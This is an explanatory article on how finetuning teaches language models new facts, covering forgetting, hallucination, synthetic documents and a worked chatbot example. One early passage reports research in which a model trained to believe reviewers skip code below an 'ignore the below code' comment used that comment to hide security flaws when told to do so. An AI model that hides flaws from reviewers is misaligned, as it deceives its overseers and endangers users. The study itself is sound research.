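Training failed mainly on the most implausible claims. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve a physics problem, but when the researchers showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the real one. Slocum and colleagues found that their own model also used the cubic law in problems but identified it as false in a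 critique.

A model can even act on a claim that it usually identifies as false. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". When they then instructed it to hide security flaws in its programs, it sometimes added such a comment. But when it compared the true and false versions of the claim directly, it almost always identified the false one.

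These cases make it hard to say what the model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of the work by Wang and colleagues, suggests that models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. If so, a trained fact is like a trained tone in that both are sets of tendencies that may appear in one context and not in another.

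Claims that were more plausible to begin with were generally easier to teach. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the model gave the false version before finetuning explained about 60% of the variation on most tests. The model learned claims about recent events well, while claims that contradicted basic science needed more documents and remained fragile. This suggests that the hard part was overwriting well-established knowledge, as when a model failed to replace Romeo with Bob. Most facts that a company wants to teach, such as the price of a new product, contradict nothing the model has learned.

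Even successfully implanted false claims could be detected from the model's internal representations. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using those representations. The classifier identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's pretraining data ended and three of the five set before. Slocum and colleagues caution that detecting a claim this way doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves it, since the classifier may have picked up quirks of the generated documents.

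Without the web pages and some other precautions, SDF also made models bring up their trained claim where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a claim about a drug called Relyvrio could mention the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. In *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), Cloud and Slocum suspect that training on a narrow dataset has such side effects in general, and that what it teaches is also more fragile. A fact that appears in unrelated answers is spreading much as a style does, so the wide spread of a style may also be partly a result of training on nothing else.

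### How much of the difference remains

The difference between facts and behaviours very probably shrinks when both are given comparable tests. Behaviours fade when the task changes, and a model trained on tens of thousands of varied documents about a plausible fact can use that fact in estimates or code that look nothing like the training text. For a single fact trained this way, the difference may disappear.

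It might even reverse when the model is challenged. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just learned something false, and most of the plausible claims survived. The equivalent for the sarcastic model would be "You were just finetuned to be sarcastic. Answer as you normally would." Most chat models readily change their tone on request, so the sarcasm would probably disappear. But this wouldn't be quite the same kind of failure, because a model should change its tone when asked but shouldn't give up a true fact just because someone objects.

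There is little direct evidence. Only one comparison, between political conversations and factual documents, involved training on both kinds of material and testing at several distances from it. The conversations did better, but the two sides were poorly matched. Emergent misalignment concerns harmful behaviour, which may spread differently from a harmless tone. The strongest evidence about facts comes from false claims that researchers mostly implanted one at a time.

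The difference is also likely to return when a model has to learn many facts. Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating documents costs $16 to $80 per claim, depending on the model that writes them. At that rate, the documents for 4,000 facts would cost between $64,000 and $320,000. Fewer documents can be enough for plausible facts, which would lower the cost, but nobody has shown that thousands of facts trained together would still pass the far tests.

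## Whether learning facts does more damage to the model

Even if finetuning can teach a model new facts, doing so may harm the model more than teaching it a style. Training on new material can make a model worse at what it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. One symptom is hallucination, which here means giving a false answer to a question the model used to answer correctly. Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that new facts in finetuning data might teach a model to guess. Researchers have since confirmed that new facts can damage a model's recall of old ones, but much of the wider damage seems to come from how the training answers are written.

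### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short questions with short answers, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and first checked which ones Google's PaLM 2 model could already answer. They put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question.

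| Category | Before finetuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer was right in every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer was right in some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers were ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer was right | 36% |

They then finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and test accuracy had fallen most for the datasets with the largest share of unknown facts.

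A simple equation fits the results well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the facts in the dataset are known and half are unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned both.

The average understates this loss because it includes many questions that the model could never answer. On highly known questions, a model finetuned for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone scored 55.8%, compared with 98.4% for one finetuned on highly known facts. Both were trained to give short answers to the same kinds of question, so the format can't explain the difference. Stopping training at the peak avoided most of the harm (95.6% against 98.7%), but only because the model had not yet learned the new facts. Early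 stopping therefore suits developers who want to teach a task rather than new facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The finetuned model then declined to answer many test questions. After full training, it gave wrong answers to about 21% of all test questions instead of 61%, but its share of right answers also fell, from 38.8% to about 34%.

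The experiment used only short answers and one model, which is now old. But *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that also found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, both in long-form writing and with general instruction data.

### Facts the model only half knows

Finetuning on facts can harm a model even when the facts aren't new to it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, finetuned Llama and Mistral models on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of a set of true facts. The models finetuned on the lesser-known half scored 4 to 7 points lower on all three question sets. In a simulation, the gap appeared even though the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could recall it in its original form.

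Their explanation is that finetuning can reward a shortcut. If a model has only weakly stored an obscure person's occupation, it can lower its loss by ignoring the name and giving a common occupation, such as "actor". After enough of this training, the model does the same even for people whose occupations it has stored. Training on well-known facts has the opposite effect, because the model can get the right answer by using the name.

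Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, reported that models finetuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on closed-book questions than models finetuned on 240. This sounds like evidence that more finetuning of any kind is harmful. The results for Llama 3 8B show that it depends on how well the model knew the training facts:

| How often the model could complete the training facts beforehand | Accuracy after 240 examples | Accuracy after 1,920 examples |
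|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% |

The 14% figure compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 facts from the middle group, so both the number and the type of facts differ. When Ye and colleagues compared different numbers of unknown facts, their main results showed a fall of 8.9 points. They found no fall with well-known facts.

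These models saw each example only once, so they had probably learned few of the unknown facts by the time the damage appeared. In the PaLM 2 experiment, by contrast, unknown facts did little harm until the model had learned them. Training on new facts may therefore do some damage even if the model doesn't learn them.

Most of the damage was reversible. Ye and colleagues took the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts and restored the original values of the 40% of weights that had changed most. This undid 96% of the total change and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 55.4%. Restoring 60% of the weights cut accuracy to 1.5%, presumably because the model no longer answered in the trained format. If so, learning the format accounted for only a few percent of the total change.

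### Why new facts disturb old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this damage in a small model trained only on biographies of invented people. When they finetuned it on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the training data, which is called replay, helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Finetuning on people from the original set did not cause this damage.

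The attention patterns the model uses to look up a name stayed stable, which is evidence against the shortcut explanation in this case. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention. They concluded that new facts corrupt old ones mainly in the MLP layers, where the model stores links between names and details.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same division in an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). They trained it on 8,000 facts it already knew, with or without 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had reliably known.

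| Training facts | Weights trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | All | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown | All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown | MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and unknown | Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that new facts, rather than finetuning on short answers, cause a model to forget old facts. The last row shows that a model can learn a task format even when it can take in almost no new facts, which is useful when a developer wants only the format.

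They next tested which old facts the model forgets. The model learned which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model was trained on a million facts about places with realistic names, its recall of real places had fallen by 39 points. With random labels, recall never fell by more than 4 points, although the model learned those facts just as completely. Partly random names gave intermediate results.

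Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a store of links between names and answers. Learning one new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by roughly:

Change in score = η × A × ρ

Here η is the learning rate, A measures how strongly the update favours that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the model's representations of the new name and the old one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there, because it represents the two names similarly. A random label's representation overlaps little with Milan's, so teaching the model the same fact about the label hardly changes where it places Milan. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) similarly found that forgetting was concentrated in known facts whose training updates strongly opposed those of the new facts.

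The random labels also rule out the explanation that the model ran out of space, since a million new facts would then have done harm whatever the names. They are weaker evidence against the idea that finetuning teaches the model to guess. A random label looks nothing like a place name, so a model could learn to guess about labels and still answer normally about Milan. Gekhman and colleagues found damage even on types of question absent from training, and took this as a sign of learned guessing. Both mechanisms may be at work.

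The overlap account helped explain why one remedy, self-distillation, works. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a frozen copy. As the model then learned new facts, an extra term in the loss penalised it for predictions that differed from the copy's. With this penalty, recall of old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, because that penalty does not single out the changes that alter the model's answers.

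### Twenty facts, one after another

Developers who want to keep a model up to date have to add facts repeatedly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They taught each fact either with one statement repeated in two formats or with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

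After training on the twentieth fact, the model was tested with new questions about the first nineteen. It answered 1% correctly when the training had repeated a single statement of each fact, and 46% when the training had used varied examples of each fact. On a second set of invented facts, it answered 3% and 37% correctly.

They also tried distillation, in which a teacher model has the fact in its prompt and a student model without the fact learns to match the teacher's predictions. The student scored 13% on earlier facts when it trained on answers the teacher had written in advance. When the student wrote the answers itself during training and matched the teacher's predictions on them, it scored 27% or 31%, depending on how the researchers measured the mismatch. All three scores were lower than that of ordinary supervised finetuning on varied examples. But these scores combine learning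 and forgetting, so a method could score poorly because it taught the facts less well in the first place.

Varied wording also makes a fact easier to use, so it might simply have made each fact more durable. To check, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two stages separately:

| How the first fact was taught | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts with varied examples |
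|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

(The scores are for questions about the first fact after all ten later ones.)

Whether the model retained the first fact depended on how later facts were taught, while how the first fact itself was taught made no clear difference. The damage therefore depends heavily on the training text, not only on the amount of new information.

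The model had partly kept many of the facts it could no longer recall. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. Among facts taught through repeated statements, those on which the model now failed every question kept a median of 69% of their original rise in log-probability. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. The model seems to have learned to repeat recent training sentences instead of giving answers it had partly kept.

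*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier research that also supports this, in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that had seemed lost. But a higher probability for one sentence is indirect evidence, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the missing answers.

They acknowledge another weakness in their comparison. Training on varied examples changed the weights less than repeating one sentence for the same number of steps, which might explain part of the better retention. The facts also mostly contradicted what the model had learned, so the results may not carry over to facts that don't.

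Training on a small set of varied examples also did a lot of damage to the model. After it was trained on 480 short examples covering twenty facts, its average score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### When the answers get shorter

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, looked for the cause of this broader damage. They finetuned three chat models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers from either biomedical articles or engineering documents, then compared each finetuned model with its original version. The table averages the results across all six combinations of model and subject.

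| Benchmark | What it tests | Change in score (points) | Typical answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | −44.9 | 190 words, then 20 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −28.0 | 242 words, then 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | −36.0 | 122 words, then 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | −30.5 | 46 words, then 23 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.4 | No written answer |

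The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' replies to general instructions. The finetuned models became terse everywhere. One prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words, but the finetuned one wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." and broke the lowercase rule.

Across 60 finetuned models, those whose answers shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on three benchmarks. MMLU scores hardly changed because Shi and colleagues scored the test by the probability the model gave to each option, so the model didn't have to write anything. This suggests the model kept most of its knowledge, although a multiple-choice test could hide some of the loss that the earlier experiments found.

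Their remedy, also called InstructReplay, works like this:

1. Before finetuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, covering subjects such as mathematics, code and translation.
2. During finetuning, each training step combines new facts with an equal number of these saved answers.
3. On the new facts, the model learns in the usual way. On the saved answers, it has to keep its predictions close to those of the original model.

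The average loss over the five benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many new facts as before. Variations on the method show which part matters:

| What the model practised alongside the new facts | Average loss on benchmarks | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Matching the original model on the new facts' own answers | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Matching it on text it wrote without any prompt | 9.2 | 15.6 |
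| General instructions with a dataset's answers | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The method in the second row resembles the self-distillation that protected old facts well, since both apply the penalty only to the factual training examples. Here it did little to protect the model's other abilities, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the penalty covered about a tenth as many tokens as in the full method. A developer may need one safeguard for old facts and another for general behaviour.

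LoRA is a less dependable safeguard. In the same experiments, it halved the average drop, to 13.7 points, but cut the gain on new facts to 5.1. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found that LoRA caused more forgetting than full finetuning and also taught the material less well. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes a simpler method that changes only the learning rate, adjusting it according to the loss.

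InstructReplay has so far worked only on small models in short training runs. Its practice instructions also covered much the same kinds of task as the benchmarks, so it may do less to protect other abilities, such as handling very long documents.

### New facts or short answers

If terse training answers cause most of the damage to general abilities, the developer has in effect finetuned a style by accident. The model would have learned terseness from the factual data and applied it everywhere, as the slogan about form would predict. Researchers need to vary the facts and the style of the answers independently to separate their effects, but existing studies mostly vary only one.

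Gekhman and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues trained models on short answers containing only facts the models already knew, and these models kept their recall of other facts. So training on short answers doesn't seem to harm factual recall by itself. However, the tests also called for short answers, so they would not have detected the loss of other skills, such as writing a letter.

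Shi and colleagues also tested the reverse, keeping the facts but changing the style by having the original model rewrite the training answers in its own words before finetuning. The average drop in general benchmark scores shrank from 28.1 points to 11.5, so the wording of the answers accounts for up to three fifths of the damage. The true share may be smaller, because the models also learned slightly fewer facts this way. *MixSD* is based on the same idea, that a model forgets more when trained to imitate text it would not have written. It reports a better balance between learning and forgetting when the training text is closer to the model's own.

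Length is only one part of style that matters. Training the models on general instructions with a dataset's answers left their mathematics solutions as long as before but lowered their scores by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 points when the answers were the models' own. Long training texts can also do harm. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, training on document-style text about clinical guidelines lowered instruction-following by 4 to 10 points. That is far less than the 45 points lost after training on short answers, though the two results come from different models and tests.

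*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument that fitting a teacher's style can be enough to make a model forget, even when every example is correct. In its mathematical model of classification tasks, supervised finetuning makes the model's style drift towards the teacher's, while reinforcement learning on the model's own answers causes no drift.

Ordinary assistant training gives a rough idea of how much damage finetuning does when facts are only incidental. When Kaplan and colleagues finetuned Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its recall of known facts fell by 2.6 points. Training on behaviour can also cause other kinds of harm, such as emergent misalignment.

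The missing experiment would finetune copies of one model on four datasets: new facts in short answers, new facts in the model's usual style, known facts in short answers, and known facts in its usual style. Each copy would take a recall test and an instruction-following test such as IFEval. Present evidence suggests that the new facts would cause most of the loss in recall, and the short answers most of the loss in instruction-following. A copy trained to be sarcastic at its usual length would probably lose little on either test. But one trained to reply in a single blunt sentence might do as badly on IFEval as the models that learned biomedical facts.

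## When finetuning works in practice

Suppose a firm that sells coffee machines wants a chatbot to answer its customers. The chatbot should write in the firm's warm, plain tone, without exclamation marks. It needs to know 300 facts that rarely change, such as the 1.8-litre tank size of the Corvo 2 machine. It must also quote prices from a list that changes every Monday. The best method is different for the tone, the facts and the prices, mostly because they differ in how much is new to the model and how soon it goes out of date.

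### Is retrieval more accurate?

Ovadia and colleagues made the best-known comparison of finetuning and retrieval in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). Their results for Mistral 7B on questions about current events look decisive:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% |
| Finetuning on documents | 50.4% |
| Finetuning with ten paraphrases | 58.8% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% |

But this comparison was between retrieval and a weak form of finetuning, which used only document-style text. Later work found that models learn much more from questions and answers, or from many kinds of rewrite.

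In newer comparisons, finetuning comes closer to matching retrieval. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, taught Llama 2 7B the contents of 117 news articles published after its training data ended. Training on the articles alone again helped only a little. Training on up to 40 sets of rewrites, made with four prompts, worked nearly as well as retrieving the best-matching article and better than retrieving five short chunks. However, one of the prompts asked for questions and answers, and GPT-4o wrote both the rewrites and the test questions, so some training questions may have resembled the test. Without that prompt, training worked only nearly as well as retrieving the five chunks.

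*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* seems to put finetuning on questions and answers well ahead of retrieval. It tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on four-option, multi-hop questions about events of 2024. The models scored 28–33% before finetuning, 32–39% after finetuning on the articles, 65–75% with retrieval, and 81–88% after finetuning on questions and answers.

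The last result is surprising because finetuned models usually do badly on multi-hop questions. It may have little to do with facts. The question training taught a classifier to pick one of the four options. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same passages, so the classifier could have learned what correct options tend to look like. In addition, the LoRA adapters covered only attention layers, and when Kaplan and colleagues trained only those layers, their model learned 1% of the new facts. Testing the classifier on events absent from its training would show how much of its accuracy came from learned facts.

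Han and colleagues also tested training and retrieval together, training on generated questions and rewritten documents:

| Subject | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
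| Finance | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Finance | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Combining training and retrieval gave the best score every time, on average 5.9 points above retrieval alone. Training alone and retrieval alone were never more than 5 points apart. So if the training text is good, accuracy is a weak reason to choose one over the other, at least for models of this size.

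### Cost and updating

The methods differ more in what they cost and how easily a firm can change a fact.

| Method | Main cost | Changing a fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in every prompt | Extra tokens with each question | Edit the list | Usually high if the list is short |
| Retrieval | A search system and some extra tokens | Edit the document | High if the search finds the right text |
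| Finetuning | Writing the data, training and testing | Revise the data, retrain and retest | Close to retrieval with enough varied text |
| Finetuning and retrieval | Both of the above | Edit the document, and retrain if the weights hold the old fact | Best in the tests by Han and colleagues |

The firm's facts are few enough to fit in every prompt. At about 40 tokens per fact, the full list is 12,000 tokens long. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* page listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens, or $0.50 for text cached from earlier requests. Sending the list with 10,000 questions would cost $600, or $60 if it was always cached. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it would cost $90, or $9 if always cached.

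Finetuning needn't cost much either. Han and colleagues estimate that their largest run, which generated 700 million tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, would take 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. That assumes the chip always works at its theoretical peak, so a real run would take considerably longer, but the firm needs far less text. For Qwen3 8B, they estimate that matching retrieval takes about 142 times as many generated tokens as the source contains. At that ratio, the firm would need 1.7 million tokens, which GPT-5.4 mini would write for about $8 at the August price. (The ratio comes from a collection of long stories, so it may not suit a short list of facts.)

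The larger expense is probably staff time. Someone has to check the generated text and test the model, then do both again whenever a fact changes or the provider retires the base model.

### The house tone

If a model has often read text in a firm's house tone, almost nothing about the tone is new to it. The model needs only a little information to identify the tone, so the firm should first try describing it in the prompt, perhaps with two or three sample replies. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 says that the model is concise and direct by default, and that products for customers may need explicit instructions about personality and warmth. Mistral, a French AI company, also advises developers to start with prompting because it is faster and takes fewer resources, though its guide lists better results than prompting as a benefit of finetuning.

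Finetuning makes sense if the model stops keeping the right tone in long conversations, or if the firm wants to use a small, cheap model that follows instructions less well. OpenAI's guide to supervised finetuning recommends building the tests first and setting aside some data for testing. If the first 50 examples make no difference, it advises developers to rethink the task or the prompt before adding more.

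The examples should pair real customer messages, including angry and confused ones, with replies in the house tone. They should vary in subject and length so that the model doesn't also learn to repeat one topic or reply length regardless of the question. Any product fact or price in a reply should also appear in that example's prompt. Otherwise the firm would be training the model to state details it hasn't been given, which could encourage it to make them up.

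### The 300 product facts

Nearly all the product facts are new to the model. If each contains about 10 bits, they total 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which any adapter can hold. Some will be easier to learn because they follow a pattern, such as a voltage that depends on the country of sale.

The firm should start by putting the whole list in the prompt, and switch to retrieval if the list grows too long. Finetuning is worth adding if the model still answers badly when the right text is in the prompt, or if the chatbot has to run where it can't fetch documents. The results from Han and colleagues suggest that if the firm does finetune, it should keep retrieval as well.

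Training would need many versions of each fact. To teach a model recent news, Yamamoto and Kawahara's *PASTA* (2026) generated 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for each of 128 articles, and did this in each of seven rounds. If the firm has 30 product pages with ten facts each, one round of the same approach would produce 6,000 paraphrases and 1,500 question-answer pairs, or about five questions per fact.

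A small amount of generated training data may be enough. *DKL* (2026) reports that, with its training method, generated questions and answers half as long as the source documents did only 2.24% worse than eight times that amount. A rival method gained more than 10% from the same increase. The firm should therefore start with a modest set and add more only while its test scores keep rising.

The wording matters as well:

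- **Name the product in every text.** Han and colleagues found that leaving out details such as a story's title or a company's name lowered accuracy. A paraphrase that says only "the tank holds 1.8 litres" doesn't tell the model which machine it describes.
- **Explain the answers.** In the same study, training on bare answers worked poorly compared with answers that included a short explanation. Very short answers can also make a model terse everywhere.
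- **Use the house tone.** The model will pick up some style from the answers whatever the firm does, so it might as well be the right one.
- **Write out likely consequences.** If customers will ask which filters fit two machines, the training text should say so, because the model may not combine the separate facts itself.

The firm should also mix in general instructions with the original model's own answers, to protect the model's other abilities.

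### Training by preference after the facts are in

A model that has stored the product facts may still fail to give them when asked. Yamamoto and Kawahara address this in *Style-Debiased DPO*, which adds a second stage after continued pretraining. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers to the same question. Each pair has a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the loss is:

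L = −log σ(β × Δ)

Δ is how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Lowering the loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

An obvious way to get the pairs is to use the correct answer from the source as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. This works if the model's answer is wrong. If the model's answer is also correct and differs only in style, ordinary DPO still lowers its probability, which may weaken correct knowledge along with the style. For example, the model might say, "The Corvo 2 has a 1.8-litre tank, so it makes several cups before you need to refill it," when the source's answer is "1.8 litres". In two experiments by Yamamoto and Kawahara,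 about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct in the first and 85% in the second.

Their method works as follows:

1. Have a language model judge whether each rejected answer is factually correct.
2. If it is wrong, train on the pair as usual.
3. If it is right, reverse the pair, so that training favours the model's own answer over the reference answer.
4. Multiply the loss for the reversed pairs by w = p/(1 − p), where p is the share of all pairs whose rejected answer is wrong.

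The weight w cancels the effects of style. If 33 of 100 pairs have a wrong rejected answer, w is 33/67, or about 0.49. The 33 ordinary pairs push the model towards the style of the reference answers with a total strength of 33. The 67 reversed pairs push it the other way with a total strength of 67 × 33/67, which is also 33. This leaves only the push from wrong answers towards right ones. The effects of style cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if all pairs differ in style in the same way.

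Dropping the pairs in which both answers are right doesn't solve the problem, because the answers in each remaining pair still differ in style as well as truth. In the experiments, this filtering left accuracy almost unchanged.

The first experiment used Llama 3 8B and the 265 articles and stories from the EntiGraph study. The second used Llama 3.1 8B and AToKE, a set of 8,819 facts that have changed over time. Its questions cover both the old fact and the new one, so a model has to match each to the right period.

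| Training | Articles and stories | Facts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining only | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Followed by ordinary DPO | 52.8–56.8%, depending on settings | 73.8% |
| Followed by style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The gain on the articles took 10.9 million tokens of preference data. Continued pretraining would need about 409 million more tokens to achieve the same gain, according to the published EntiGraph curve. This comparison leaves out the work of generating and judging the model's answers. The 59.2% is the best result from one run, and the average over three runs was 58.6%. The result on changed facts is much larger, but it comes from a single run in which a language model did the grading.

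Some of the gain on the articles may come from a change in style. After continued pretraining, the model left out its reasoning. After style-debiased DPO, it wrote about 200 words, giving its reasons before its answer, and writing out reasoning helps models recall stored facts. Whether or not style contributed, the model must have stored more than it could readily produce, which fits the view that new facts are stored but hard to use.

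This stage is worth trying only if the firm has already trained the product facts into the weights. Ordinary DPO may be a good choice for the house tone, however, because the firm wants the model to learn a difference in style there. OpenAI recommends DPO for chat messages with the right tone in its table of finetuning methods. The two answers in each training pair should state the same facts, so that only the tone differs.

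### The weekly price list

A price list of 300 items contains about 3,000 bits if each price is a whole number of euros up to 1,000. That is as much new information as the product facts contain, but a new list arrives every week. After a year of weekly training, the firm would have taught the model 156,000 bits, and only the last 3,000 would be current.

The firm should keep prices out of the weights and look them up when a customer asks. Otherwise it would have to keep retraining the model as prices changed, and O'Neill and colleagues found that models lose much of what they learned in earlier updates. Any old prices left in the weights could also interfere with retrieval. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, found that retrieval worked significantly worse for facts that had changed than for facts the model had never known, even when the retrieved text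 was sufficient. The likely reason is that the text conflicts with what the model has already learned.

Results on AToKE show that a model can learn both the old and new versions of a fact. But this took 19.7 million tokens of continued pretraining and a pool of 387,287 preference pairs, and the old version isn't always needed. For example, few customers need to know last month's price.

Prices should appear in the training data only in the tone examples, where the model copies a price from the prompt into a well-written reply.

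### What to test

The firm should run every test on the original model as well, with questions that don't appear in the training data.

| Test | House tone | Product facts | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answer a typical customer | What size is the Corvo 2's tank? | What does the Corvo 2 cost? |
| Reworded question | Write something unlike the training examples, such as a notice about late deliveries | Which machine holds 1.8 litres? | Can I get a Corvo 2 for €300? |
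| Multi-hop question | Refuse a refund politely, following the returns policy | Does the Corvo 2's filter also fit the Corvo 4? | What do a Corvo 2 and two suitable filters cost together? |
| Unrelated ability | Follow exact instructions about length and format | Solve arithmetic problems and answer general questions | Answer questions that have nothing to do with prices |

(A tone has no facts to combine, so its multi-hop test combines the tone with another rule.)

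Changing one price to something unlikely, such as €7 for an espresso machine, is a good extra check. If the chatbot quotes a more normal price, it is not relying on the list.

Retrieval should also be tested on unrelated abilities. When Abonizio and colleagues put a retrieved news article in front of questions from seven unrelated benchmarks, accuracy fell more than it did after most kinds of training. A well-designed system would add no article when it finds nothing relevant, but the firm should check that it does this.

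### OpenAI's withdrawal from finetuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve finetuning service, which a firm like this one might have used, in three stages:

- **7 May 2026:** organisations that had never finetuned a model could no longer start.
- **2 July 2026:** organisations that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days lost access to training.
- **6 January 2027:** the remaining customers can create no new finetuning jobs.

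Existing finetuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, eight days after training ends. A firm that sets its tone with a prompt can try the same prompt on a newer model, but a firm that finetuned GPT-4.1 for tone will have to train another model.

OpenAI's stated reason, that prompting newer models is now cheaper and faster, applies only to finetuning for form. A model can follow instructions perfectly and still lack facts such as the size of the Corvo 2's tank. The closure also doesn't show that finetuning fails. In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, says that finetuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. He says the same of retrieval systems based on vector search.

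Finetuning for tone may still make sense when prompting is not enough. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates characters with a finetuned GPT-4.1 says that a prompt and retrieval did not produce a consistent personality. This is one person's experience with an older model.

Developers can also finetune elsewhere. Sawers reported in May that Google still offered managed finetuning for Gemini, as Amazon did for Anthropic's Claude, and that LoRA remained available for open models. Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize said that most developers now work on prompts, tools and tests, while a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition train models more than ever. According to Voss, those companies rely on continuous reinforcement learning, which can improve what a model does but, with simple rewards, mostly can't teach it new facts.
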